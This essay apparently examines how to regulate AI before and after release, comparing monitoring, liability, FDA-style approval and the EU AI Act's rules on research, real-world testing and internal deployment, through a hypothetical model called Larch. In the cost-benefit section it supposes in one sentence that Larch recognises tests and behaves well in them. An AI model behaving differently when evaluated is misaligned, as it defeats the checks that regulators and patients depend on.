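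In the study's most striking but least secure result, Mumtaz and colleagues found full or partial compliance with the EU monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents that companies had detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of the others. They caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways too. Their software also treated the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so part of the difference results from the method itself.

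### When nobody can withdraw the system

Whether a correction is possible depends on who controls the system. Abraham and colleagues contrast driverless cars with deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of people). After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its driverless operations. Regulators could deal with one company running an identifiable fleet under permits. But people had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and no regulator can recall it from anonymous users.

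Platforms that spread the results may still help. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis, which adjusted for media attention and the availability of tools, reports of deepfake incidents fell significantly when TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. Broad international measures between 2022 and 2024 had no such effect. This is weak evidence about causes, because the analysis relies on news reports and measures the availability of tools by their popularity on a website for programmers. But it makes sense that a rule works better when it applies to someone who can remove the material.

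Participants in the NIST workshops likewise called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", but some control can remain after release. Many businesses run open-weight models on rented computers, and Stein and colleagues point out that the company hosting the model still receives usage data. If Larch's weights were public, the hosting company could warn its customers about the dosing fault or stop offering the faulty version. Someone who runs Larch on their own machine has no such host and may never hear about the fault.

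### Slow, hidden and irreversible harm

Some harms escape monitoring even when the developer keeps control and analyses every log. A reporting system for individual incidents has no obvious place for a small harm spread over thousands of people. If Larch gradually made junior doctors worse at diagnosis, no single conversation would look wrong, and Clio would show only ordinary medical questions. For diffuse or private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and company data instead of incident reports. Such surveys take time, and they show a change clearly only if somebody measured the doctors' skills before they started using Larch.

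Other harms are serious for the person affected, who has no way to notice them. Suppose a recruiter's software, built on Larch, rejects 52% of applicants from one part of a city and 48% of equally qualified applicants from another. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks like any other. Only a comparison of thousands of decisions would reveal the difference, and the recruiter would have to keep the data on those decisions and choose to compare them.

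The last limit is delay. If one in a million of Larch's 100 million daily conversations causes harm, and the developer takes 30 days to notice and correct the fault, 3,000 people will have suffered by then. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was obvious within days, but driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the AI Incident Database. Late detection may be good enough for a wrong bill or a bad translation, but when the harm is irreversible, it can only help prevent further cases.

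### What only real use can reveal

Defenders of monitoring can accept all these limits and still argue that only monitoring can fill a gap in testing before release. Testers look for what they can imagine. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. With Clio, Anthropic could find the spam network without having to imagine it first.

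The argument is even stronger for combined effects. Suppose that most recruiters in a city come to use software built on Larch. A test of each product might show a tolerably small error rate. But if every product makes the same mistake about an applicant, every firm that uses one will turn that person down, whereas independent recruiters would probably have disagreed. The harm comes from the number of firms relying on the same model, which no test of a single product can measure. Records of which firms use which model could reveal it, and these are part of the integration and usage information that Stein and colleagues want governments to collect.

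Trials and simulations can uncover some surprises before release, when fewer people are at risk. But no trial can include the choices that thousands of firms and millions of users have yet to make.

Monitoring of this kind also needs preparation. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later if nobody records it from the start. For example, if the hospital group doesn't count the dosing questions its doctors ask in the first year, nobody will be able to calculate that year's error rate. So a regulator who prefers to judge Larch by its results in use still has to impose some duties before release, at least on what the companies must record and who may see it.

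## Choosing when to intervene: approval, recall and liability

A government can require a company to get approval before it sells a product, order the product off the market later, or leave victims to sue. Victims sue only after an injury, but the prospect of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour much earlier. If Larch's developer were certain to pay for every injury, it would have good reason to take any precaution that cost less than the injuries it prevented, and no official would have to specify which ones.

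Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of being sued, and administrative costs. Lawsuits have the advantage when the company understands the risk better than officials do, as Larch's developer probably does. They may also cost less to administer, since a court hears only cases in which someone claims to have been hurt, while an inspector has to examine harmless products too. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $50 billion loses no more by causing $500 billion of damage than by causing $50 billion. A company also pays nothing if nobody sues, and rejected job applicants are unlikely to sue if they don't know that Larch played a part.

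Rules don't depend on a victim coming forward, but the officials who write them may misjudge the risk. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that society generally gains from using both.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a dilemma for officials. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

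Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also politically difficult, because groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct control.

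Collingridge expected early predictions to fail, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and fix at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open. The hospital group could follow this advice by buying software that works with other models besides Larch, and by making sure its doctors can still look up a dose without any model.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad mistakes will be. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. This is a fair criticism of Collingridge's claim that a planner can judge flexibility from the system alone. But as Croy also argues, we are rarely completely ignorant, and the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.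 A regulator may not be able to predict how Larch will affect doctors' skills, but may still know that nobody can recall its weights once they are public.

Mergers present the same difficulty. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects become clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. Such a promise can help because a company that may have to undo a merger has less reason to invest in making it work.

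### An audit before release or after trouble

Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance. In their numerical example, the lender can choose a risky algorithm, which approves many borrowers, or a conservative one. Good and bad economic times are equally likely, and the training data help predict which will occur. The data look promising three-quarters of the time, and good times then follow with a probability of two-thirds. When the data do not look promising, bad times are certain.

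The regulator wants risky lending when the data look promising and conservative lending when they don't. The lender expects more profit from risky lending in both cases. If an audit costs the regulator an amount *a*, the regulator's average payoff, in arbitrary units, is as follows:

| Regime | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|
| No rule | 2 |
| Ban on risky lending, set before training | 2 |
| Heavy penalty whenever risky lending ends badly | 2 |
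| Audit of the algorithm before release | 2.75 − *a* |
| The same audit, but only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − *a*/4 |

The ban prevents bad loans but also useful ones. The heavy penalty has the same effect, because the lender, fearing a downturn, avoids risky loans even when the data look promising. In an audit, officials can look at the data the lender had and ask whether its choice was reasonable.

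Postponing the audit until a bad outcome occurs saves money without changing the lender's choice. The lender knows that a bad outcome will trigger an audit, so it chooses as if an audit were certain. A lender that obeys the rule still has a bad outcome a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays for an audit in only a quarter of cases. An audit before release is worth having if it costs less than 0.75, and a postponed one if it costs less than 3.

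The comparison is less favourable to audits than it looks in the table, because the result for penalties depends on their size. The heavy penalty leaves the lender with a loss of 6. A lighter penalty that only wiped out the lender's profit would lead the lender to make the choices the regulator wants, for a payoff of 2.75 and without an audit. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty would work here, but point out that it could fail if good times were possible even after discouraging data, because a lender with little to lose might then gamble on them.

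The model also assumes that officials know how well the training data predict later conditions and, in the basic version, that they can understand the algorithm. If the algorithm is complex, they might see only a simplified description of it. Gillis and colleagues add a third, badly built algorithm to show what can go wrong. A description that only distinguished this algorithm from the other two would seem informative but would be useless, because it would group risky and conservative lending together, and the lender and regulator disagree about which of those to choose.

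A postponed audit works by deterrence, so it does nothing about faults the company doesn't know it has.

### When a check is worth the delay

Whether to hold a product back for a check is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the product has a serious defect and *c* the chance that the check finds it. Let *H* be the harm the defect would do before someone withdrew the product, *D* the number of days the check takes, and *b* the benefit lost on each of those days. Ignoring the cost of the check itself, it is worth doing when

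*c* × *p* × *H* > *D* × *b*

Suppose the hospital group wants to use Larch to send appointment reminders. Larch has a 10% chance of having a defect that sends patients to the wrong clinic, and a 30-day check would find the defect 60% of the time. The defect would cost $20,000 a day for ten days, so *H* is $200,000 and the check prevents an expected $12,000 of harm. If the reminders save $5,000 a day, the 30-day delay costs $150,000. The hospital group should start sending reminders and watch for complaints, unless the check can be shortened to less than 2.4 days.

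Now suppose Larch will recommend drug doses. The chance of a serious defect is only 2%, but the defect would kill one patient a day for 40 days before anybody traced the deaths to it. If officials value each death at $10 million, *H* is $400 million. The same check now prevents an expected $4.8 million of harm. If the tool saves $50,000 a day in doctors' time, the delay costs $1.5 million, and a check lasting up to 96 days would be worthwhile.

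Irreversible harm does not settle the matter by itself, as three changes to the dosing example show:

| Dosing example | Harm prevented (*c* × *p* × *H*) | Cost of delay (*D* × *b*) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.8 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Monitoring finds the defect in 4 days instead of 40 | $0.48 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The check finds only 10% of defects | $0.8 million | $1.5 million | No |
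| The tool also prevents a death every 50 days | $4.8 million | $7.5 million | No |

Good monitoring can therefore replace some checking, though even in the faster case four patients would die if the tool had the defect. The check might find only 10% of defects if Larch recognised most tests and behaved well in them. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients whom a good tool would have saved die while officials examine it. But if the developer published the weights, withdrawing the tool would not limit *H*, and the case for checking first would be much stronger.

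These calculations are no more accurate than the guesses they rely on. A test that finds no problems puts an upper limit on *p* only for conditions like those of the test, and nobody can calculate *H* for an unforeseen harm. The formula also leaves out good products that a check rejects and the extra care a company may take because it expects a check.

### How later rules affect earlier care

How carefully a company checks a product for harm before launch depends on what it expects regulators to do afterward. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a company that divides limited resources between making a product work and finding out whether it is harmful, and a regulator that can investigate only after launch. Whoever can investigate at lower cost should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues suggest this would be regulators in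 aerospace, where methods of assessing harm are well established, and companies in the case of digital platforms, which regulators find hard to assess.

They also find, more troublingly, that the fines and bans that lead the regulator to make the best decisions after launch leave the company no reason to investigate beforehand. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, evidence of harm can only bring the company a fine. If the regulator would ban such a product, the company could escape the ban by producing evidence, but the fine would take all its profit. To encourage early investigation, a government has to accept some worse decisions later, for example by limiting fines.

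The model covers products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos, and the regulator in it has no power to act before launch. But Larch's developer can repair a hosted AI model, and a law could require it to investigate and disclose what it finds. The result is therefore a reason to combine penalties with a duty to test. Competition might help a little, because although each competing company investigates less than a monopolist would, the chance that at least one discovers the harm can be higher.

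Where approval exists, officials need one standard for letting a product onto the market and another for keeping it there. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) calculate in *Regulation with Experimentation* that the first should be at least as high as the second. Suppose officials would approve a product once they were 80% confident that it was good, and withdraw it if their confidence fell below 50%. If they are 60% confident in a product that is not yet on sale, they should wait, because more testing could settle the question while few people are exposed. If the product is already on sale, they should leave it there, because withdrawing it would give up its likely benefits and further evidence from its use.

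Henry and colleagues also find that approval should be lenient for products that would greatly benefit the public. The company pays for the testing but receives only part of the benefit, so a very strict standard may lead it to abandon a good product. They would also shield companies from lawsuits over such products once they are approved. Where the public benefit is small, they would keep liability to discourage companies from pursuing too many doubtful projects.

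They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of leniency backed by the threat of lawsuits. American officials certified it after less than two years of tests, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The prospect of enormous claims did not prevent the crashes, though one failure does not refute an economic model. The model also assumes that the company's test results are public, but AI test results often are not.

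### What medical devices add

The United States regulates medical devices both before and after sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires experiments on new drugs and the riskiest devices, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell them. After approval, the FDA can order more studies, inspect factories, collect reports of harm, change the label or remove the product. Henry and colleagues put the average time from early testing to approval at three to seven years for devices and twelve years for drugs.

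Software that changes after approval fits this sequence badly, since a new review for every update would be slow. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and can then make them without a new application as long as it keeps to the plan. The maker of a scan-reading program, for example, might get permission in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided its accuracy stayed above an agreed level. The FDA therefore assesses the method of changing the product as well as the product itself. This approach works for changes the manufacturer can foresee, which are a small part of what might happen to a general-purpose model.

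Duties are harder to enforce after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A company can't sell a product until it produces the evidence needed for approval, but once the product is earning money, the company has little to gain from a study that might reveal problems. The FDA still has some influence, because companies with new products on the way want to stay on good terms with it.

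One control can also interfere with another. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA approval can protect a device's manufacturer from lawsuits under state law, but held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that approval gives drug companies no such protection. When approval blocks lawsuits, patients depend more on the FDA to make the right decision and to notice its mistakes.

### Whether frontier AI should need approval

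Supporters of an "FDA for AI" want that kind of control over market entry. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong reason to obey the law because they can't sell without approval, whereas rich technology companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. Requiring approval also makes companies produce evidence that might otherwise never exist. The institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one.

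Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best policy for drugs, but they doubt that regulators could simply copy it for frontier AI. A drug is a particular molecule, while countless people can modify a model or build it into something else. Toxicologists know that drugs often damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. There are no comparably established warning signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. Someone may also steal and run a model that has been rejected, whereas a rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. AI developers can test their models in private, but regulators can usually tell when a company is conducting a drug trial.

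Some of these problems may be manageable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice and report it, even if the developer kept quiet. The lack of known danger signs is harder to fix. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator that approved Larch after testing for the wrong dangers would make the same mistake. Approval could itself then do harm if hospitals watched Larch less closely because of it.

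A common objection is that approval protects large companies from competition. Carpenter and Ezell partly support this, since they expect big developers to cope better with testing and reporting requirements. They also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. If so, the system depends on some of the concentration that critics fear, and a government can't expect to remove it by simplifying the paperwork.

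In July 2026 the Cato Institute criticised the evaluation process set up by a White House order, calling its standards obscure and seemingly arbitrary. Export controls had shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, yet nobody knew what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A check without a published standard still has all the drawbacks of delay, and outsiders can't judge how often it finds real defects.

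*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, makes the opposite criticism, that approval at release comes too late. It recommends deciding which systems are too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees before development starts. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in use may change so much that its original evaluation no longer applies. Deciding earlier would deal with theft and internal misuse, but officials would have to decide when they had the least evidence. Such early decisions are easier to defend for a short list of extreme dangers than for AI in general.

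Approval fits a finished product with a defined job, such as a tool that recommends drug doses, much better than it fits Larch itself. Officials can specify what a dosing tool should do, count its errors and identify the company responsible. Other rules would have to address dangers in the underlying model, and those rules might include an approval requirement limited to a few severe capabilities that testers know how to measure.

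American drug regulation took decades to reach its present form. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof that they worked from 1962, after particular crises and improvements in the science of testing. European regulators began with weaker standards and moved towards the American ones. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, starting with reporting rules and better evaluations that prepare for an approval system. They also recognise the danger that regulators could learn what to test for from a crisis that is hard to recover from.

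## How the EU AI Act separates research, real-world testing and the market

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 as a product safety law, and most of its duties begin when somebody sells a system or starts using it. The Act bans a few practices outright and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which include recruitment, so it would cover the recruitment agency's software built on Larch. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product that already needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. A tool built on Larch that recommends drug doses would almost certainly come under Annex I as medical software.

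The company that develops an AI system, which the Act calls the provider, has to establish that the system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. EU officials do not usually approve the system first, and in most Annex III cases the provider assesses compliance itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, so many of the duties described here are law but do not yet apply.

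### Placing on the market and putting into service

A new system comes within the Act when it is placed on the market or put into service. AI Act Explorer's *Article 2*, part of an online edition of the amended law, defines both terms. Placing on the market means first making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it (the "deployer") or for the provider's own use in the Union. In both cases the supply must be for the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

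If a software company offers the dosing tool to European hospitals, it places the tool on the market. If the hospital group builds the tool itself and starts using it on its wards, it puts the tool into service. The group then becomes the provider and has a provider's duties, even though it has never sold software.

These events decide when the duties begin, but meeting those duties requires much earlier work. A provider of a high-risk system must have managed the system's risks, checked the quality of its training data, kept technical documents and designed it so that people can oversee it. In Gillis and colleagues' terms, the rules target development, although nobody checks compliance until release, so a provider never has to account for a project that fails before then.

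### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any system or model whose "sole purpose", both during development and once it enters service, is scientific research and development. The exclusion lasts as long as research remains the only purpose. A university team that builds a model of how kidneys clear a drug, and uses it only to study kidneys, can run it for years without coming under the Act.

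The exclusion in Article 2(8) is broader but temporary. It covers research, testing and development on any system, including commercial ones, until the system reaches the market or enters service. The dosing tool's developer can rely on it throughout the design stage. Other laws still apply under both exclusions, so EU data protection law continues to protect patients' records.

Recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law, explain why the Act has two exclusions. Recital 25 (AI Act Explorer) distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until release. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo (2025, revised 2026), in the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, looks to the EU's chemicals law for guidance. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a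 substance a year, while product research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production.

By analogy, Pistillo suggests asking how large an AI project is and what it is for. Training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while finding a way to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. He admits that the analogy has problems. Large projects can be scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and EU data protection law treats privately funded and applied research as scientific whatever its size. Purpose is no clearer, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

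Because of this vagueness, critics say the research exemption invites evasion. A company could describe a valuable internal system as a scientific instrument, and neither exclusion requires it to tell a regulator. The word "sole" is the main safeguard. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, whom Pistillo cites, say the exemption arguably ends when a system is released to the public, since a public release is unlikely to have only a scientific purpose. That argument does not apply to systems that stay inside the company.

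Other critics worry instead that the exemption is too narrow for ordinary research. The university team might adapt Larch, which was not developed solely for science, instead of building its own model. Pistillo thinks the team's system might still qualify, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models" and only one of them may need to meet the test. He notes that another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. A teaching hospital that wants both to publish a paper and to treat its patients better has a further difficulty, because research is not its only purpose. Recital 109 seems more generous, since it mentions people who merely use models for research, but Pistillo points out that a recital cannot override an article.

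Both criticisms can be correct. The test depends on a declared purpose, so it favours an organisation with lawyers who can document a single purpose over a hospital that is candid about having two. The harm to research is smaller than it may sound, though, because the Act places few requirements on systems that are not high-risk, even without an exemption.

### Leaving the laboratory

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in "real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

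A test of this kind does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions of Article 57, which covers supervised schemes called sandboxes, or Article 60, which covers tests outside them. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 141* explains the conditions as protection for the people involved. They also protect the provider, because a company that ignores them may be treated in law as having put an unassessed product into service.

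Under Article 60, the provider must write a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the provider may treat the test as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The provider must also register the test in an EU database. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.

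Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and then fix the problem, suspend the test or end it. The authority can inspect without warning, and the provider remains liable for any damage.

Article 61 requires informed consent before anyone takes part in a real-world test. The provider must explain the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted. Police tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible.

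These protections limit what a trial can prove. Suppose 1,000 patients a month agree to take part and none suffers a harmful error. After six months, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 1 in 2,000 on the rate of harmful errors, and after the full year about 1 in 4,000. These bounds apply only to patients like those who agreed, and people too ill or confused to consent may be the ones for whom the right dose is hardest to calculate. Testing on them without permission would yield better statistics but be much harder to defend.

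Until 2026, Article 60 covered only the purposes in Annex III, so the dosing tool could not have been tested under it. The omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. Section B covers vehicles, aircraft and, since the omnibus, machinery. For these, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests and write its own framework. The frameworks must copy many of the conditions in Article 60, but not the one about reversing or disregarding the system's output, perhaps because some outputs, such as a car's braking, cannot be undone.

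### Sandboxes

A company that wants more help can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which it develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The two agree on a plan, which can include tests on real people with agreed safeguards. The authority advises on risks and legal requirements, and afterwards writes a report that the company can use as evidence when it assesses the system. Other authorities must take the report into account favourably, but it does not prove that the system complies.

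In finance, where sandboxes began, they often let a firm operate without the usual licence. AI sandboxes offer less freedom. A company that follows the plan and the authority's advice in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but few of the Act's duties apply before release. The protection could matter more for fines under other laws, which it covers if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision. It is doubtful, however, that the Act can limit a data protection authority's power to impose fines, since it also states that it does not affect those authorities' powers.

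The main benefit of a sandbox is probably the advice, which matters most to small companies that cannot afford much advice elsewhere. Regulators also see systems before release, which would seldom happen under the self-assessment procedure alone. The omnibus gave countries an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox running. It also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open one for the systems it supervises.

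### One dosing tool in four settings

Suppose a software company has built the dosing tool on Larch, and the hospital group agrees to help develop it.

They first run the tool in a laboratory on the records of patients treated years ago. Article 2(8) excludes this work from the Act. The hospital still needs a lawful basis for using the records, and a breach of confidentiality at this stage could do as much harm as a later one.

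The company then connects the tool to live records, but stores its recommendations where no doctor or nurse can see them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of shadow trial, but the Act does not make clear how to classify it. On one reading, it is ordinary development, because the tool is meant to advise doctors and nobody reads its advice. There is also no outcome that a patient could ask to have reversed. On the other reading, it is real-world testing, because a working hospital is not a laboratory or a simulation, and the company is gathering data to check the tool, as the definition describes.

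The second reading would require the company to get consent from every patient whose records pass through the tool, which could make a nearly harmless test harder to run than the laboratory work it improves on. The first reading fits the purpose of the safeguards better. But neither the Act nor the omnibus settles which reading applies, so a cautious company would ask the authority before connecting the tool.

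In the third setting, doctors at two of the hospitals see the recommendations for six months and decide whether to follow them. This is testing in real-world conditions, so Articles 60 and 61 apply in full unless the company uses a sandbox. People must be able to disregard the output, and here they must be able to do so before the nurse gives the drug, because nobody can reverse a dose that a patient has swallowed. If a doctor accepts every recommendation without thinking, the test would still meet the wording of this requirement but not its purpose. The omnibus leaves in place the separate rules on clinical investigations in EU medical device law, so the company may need permission under both laws.

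Finally, the company sells the tool and doctors use it every day. The company has now placed it on the market, so it takes on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The hospital group, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell the company about problems. In December 2026, however, these duties are still 20 months away for a medical device. If the tool went on sale today, it would be regulated mainly under medical device law.

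### When an updated system becomes a new one

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III purposes, the provider does this itself. For the dosing tool, the provider follows the procedure in medical device law, which usually involves an independent body.

An assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. The Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count, even if the system keeps learning in use. The FDA similarly approves plans for future changes to a device.

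Suppose Larch's developer releases an update that raises the tool's average accuracy from 99.0% to 99.4% but lowers its accuracy for children. The tool's purpose has not changed, but it may no longer be accurate enough for some patients. The company has to test the tool again just to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

The company may not know about the update. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. The omnibus made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. Under Article 25, the hospital group would itself become the provider of the resulting system if it substantially modified the tool or put a general chatbot to a high-risk use.

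Under Article 72, the provider must also run a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on how the product performs throughout its life. The depth of monitoring should match the risk. The omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. This lets companies fit their monitoring to their products, but may make monitoring harder to compare between companies.

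Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. A provider would therefore report a fatal dose to the device authorities, but could have to file a report under the AI Act if its tool systematically gave worse advice to one ethnic group.

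### Different duties for general-purpose models

Larch itself has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates it separately as a general-purpose model. Its developer must keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on Larch, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" when its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

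These duties can begin before a model reaches the market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. Under Article 55 and the Commission's code of practice, developers are also expected to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. Pistillo points to a measure in the code that lets signatories continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, but signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

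The Commission's guidelines also use different rules to decide whether a model and a high-risk system remain the same after a change. A model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies Larch becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This rule is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation. A monthly update to Larch may therefore leave it legally the same model, even though the dosing tool needs a new assessment as a result.

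### Whether a company's own use counts

The Act does not mention internal deployment by name. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally, unless the system exists solely for scientific research. Pistillo gives the fuller version of the argument.

For AI systems, putting into service expressly includes supply "for own use in the Union", and the Act treats anyone who uses a system professionally under their own authority as a deployer. If Larch's developer gives a coding assistant to its staff in Dublin, it seems to be both putting the system into service and deploying it. If staff in California use the assistant and send its results to Dublin, the Act may still apply, because it covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the Union.

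But bringing a coding assistant within the Act as a system adds few duties, because it is not on the high-risk lists. The duties that matter for a powerful internal system, such as assessing systemic risk, belong to the rules on models. Those rules give less support to Apollo Research's argument, because they require a model to be placed on the market, and the Act never refers to putting a model into service.

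Pistillo has two replies. One is to read "placing on the market" widely enough to include supply within a business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since they list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo concedes that the reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

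Pistillo has more confidence in Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers rarely use a bare model, since it needs software and access to tools to do useful work. If the model rules did not apply, he adds, the Act would cover a company's internal use of a weak, specialised system but not of its most capable models.

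The contrary case also draws on Recital 97, which excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as nobody's rights are affected. Three engineers looking for bugs could rely on this exclusion, but a company would have more trouble doing so if it needed the model to build Larch's successor or let Larch read customers' files. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. A developer would say that its staff use an unreleased model mostly for these purposes.

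There is some tension in how Pistillo uses recitals. He refuses to let Recital 109 widen the research exemption, because a recital cannot override an article, yet he relies on Recital 97 to bring internal models within the market rules. He would presumably answer that Recital 97 interprets an unclear term and contradicts no article. That is reasonable, but a court could decide that "placing on the market" is clear enough without it. Apollo Research makes a good case for systems and a plausible one for models, and both it and Pistillo call the question open.

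Whether the Act covers internal use matters because companies can use a model privately for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. If a company releases a model in the EU, it should by then have assessed the risks from the period before release. If it never releases the model, only a reading like Apollo Research's would bring the model's internal use within the Act.

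Even that reading might not have covered the tests behind the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research accepts that Article 2(8) excludes testing before internal deployment, and the exception for real-world conditions is hard to apply to a test that the company meant to isolate. If a company has signed the code of practice, its promise to manage risks during development looks like a firmer basis for holding it to account.

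### The law in December 2026

The omnibus left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) as they were. It changed mainly the dates and the scope of real-world testing. The Act now applies in stages:

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including scope, and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
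| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for Annex I products |

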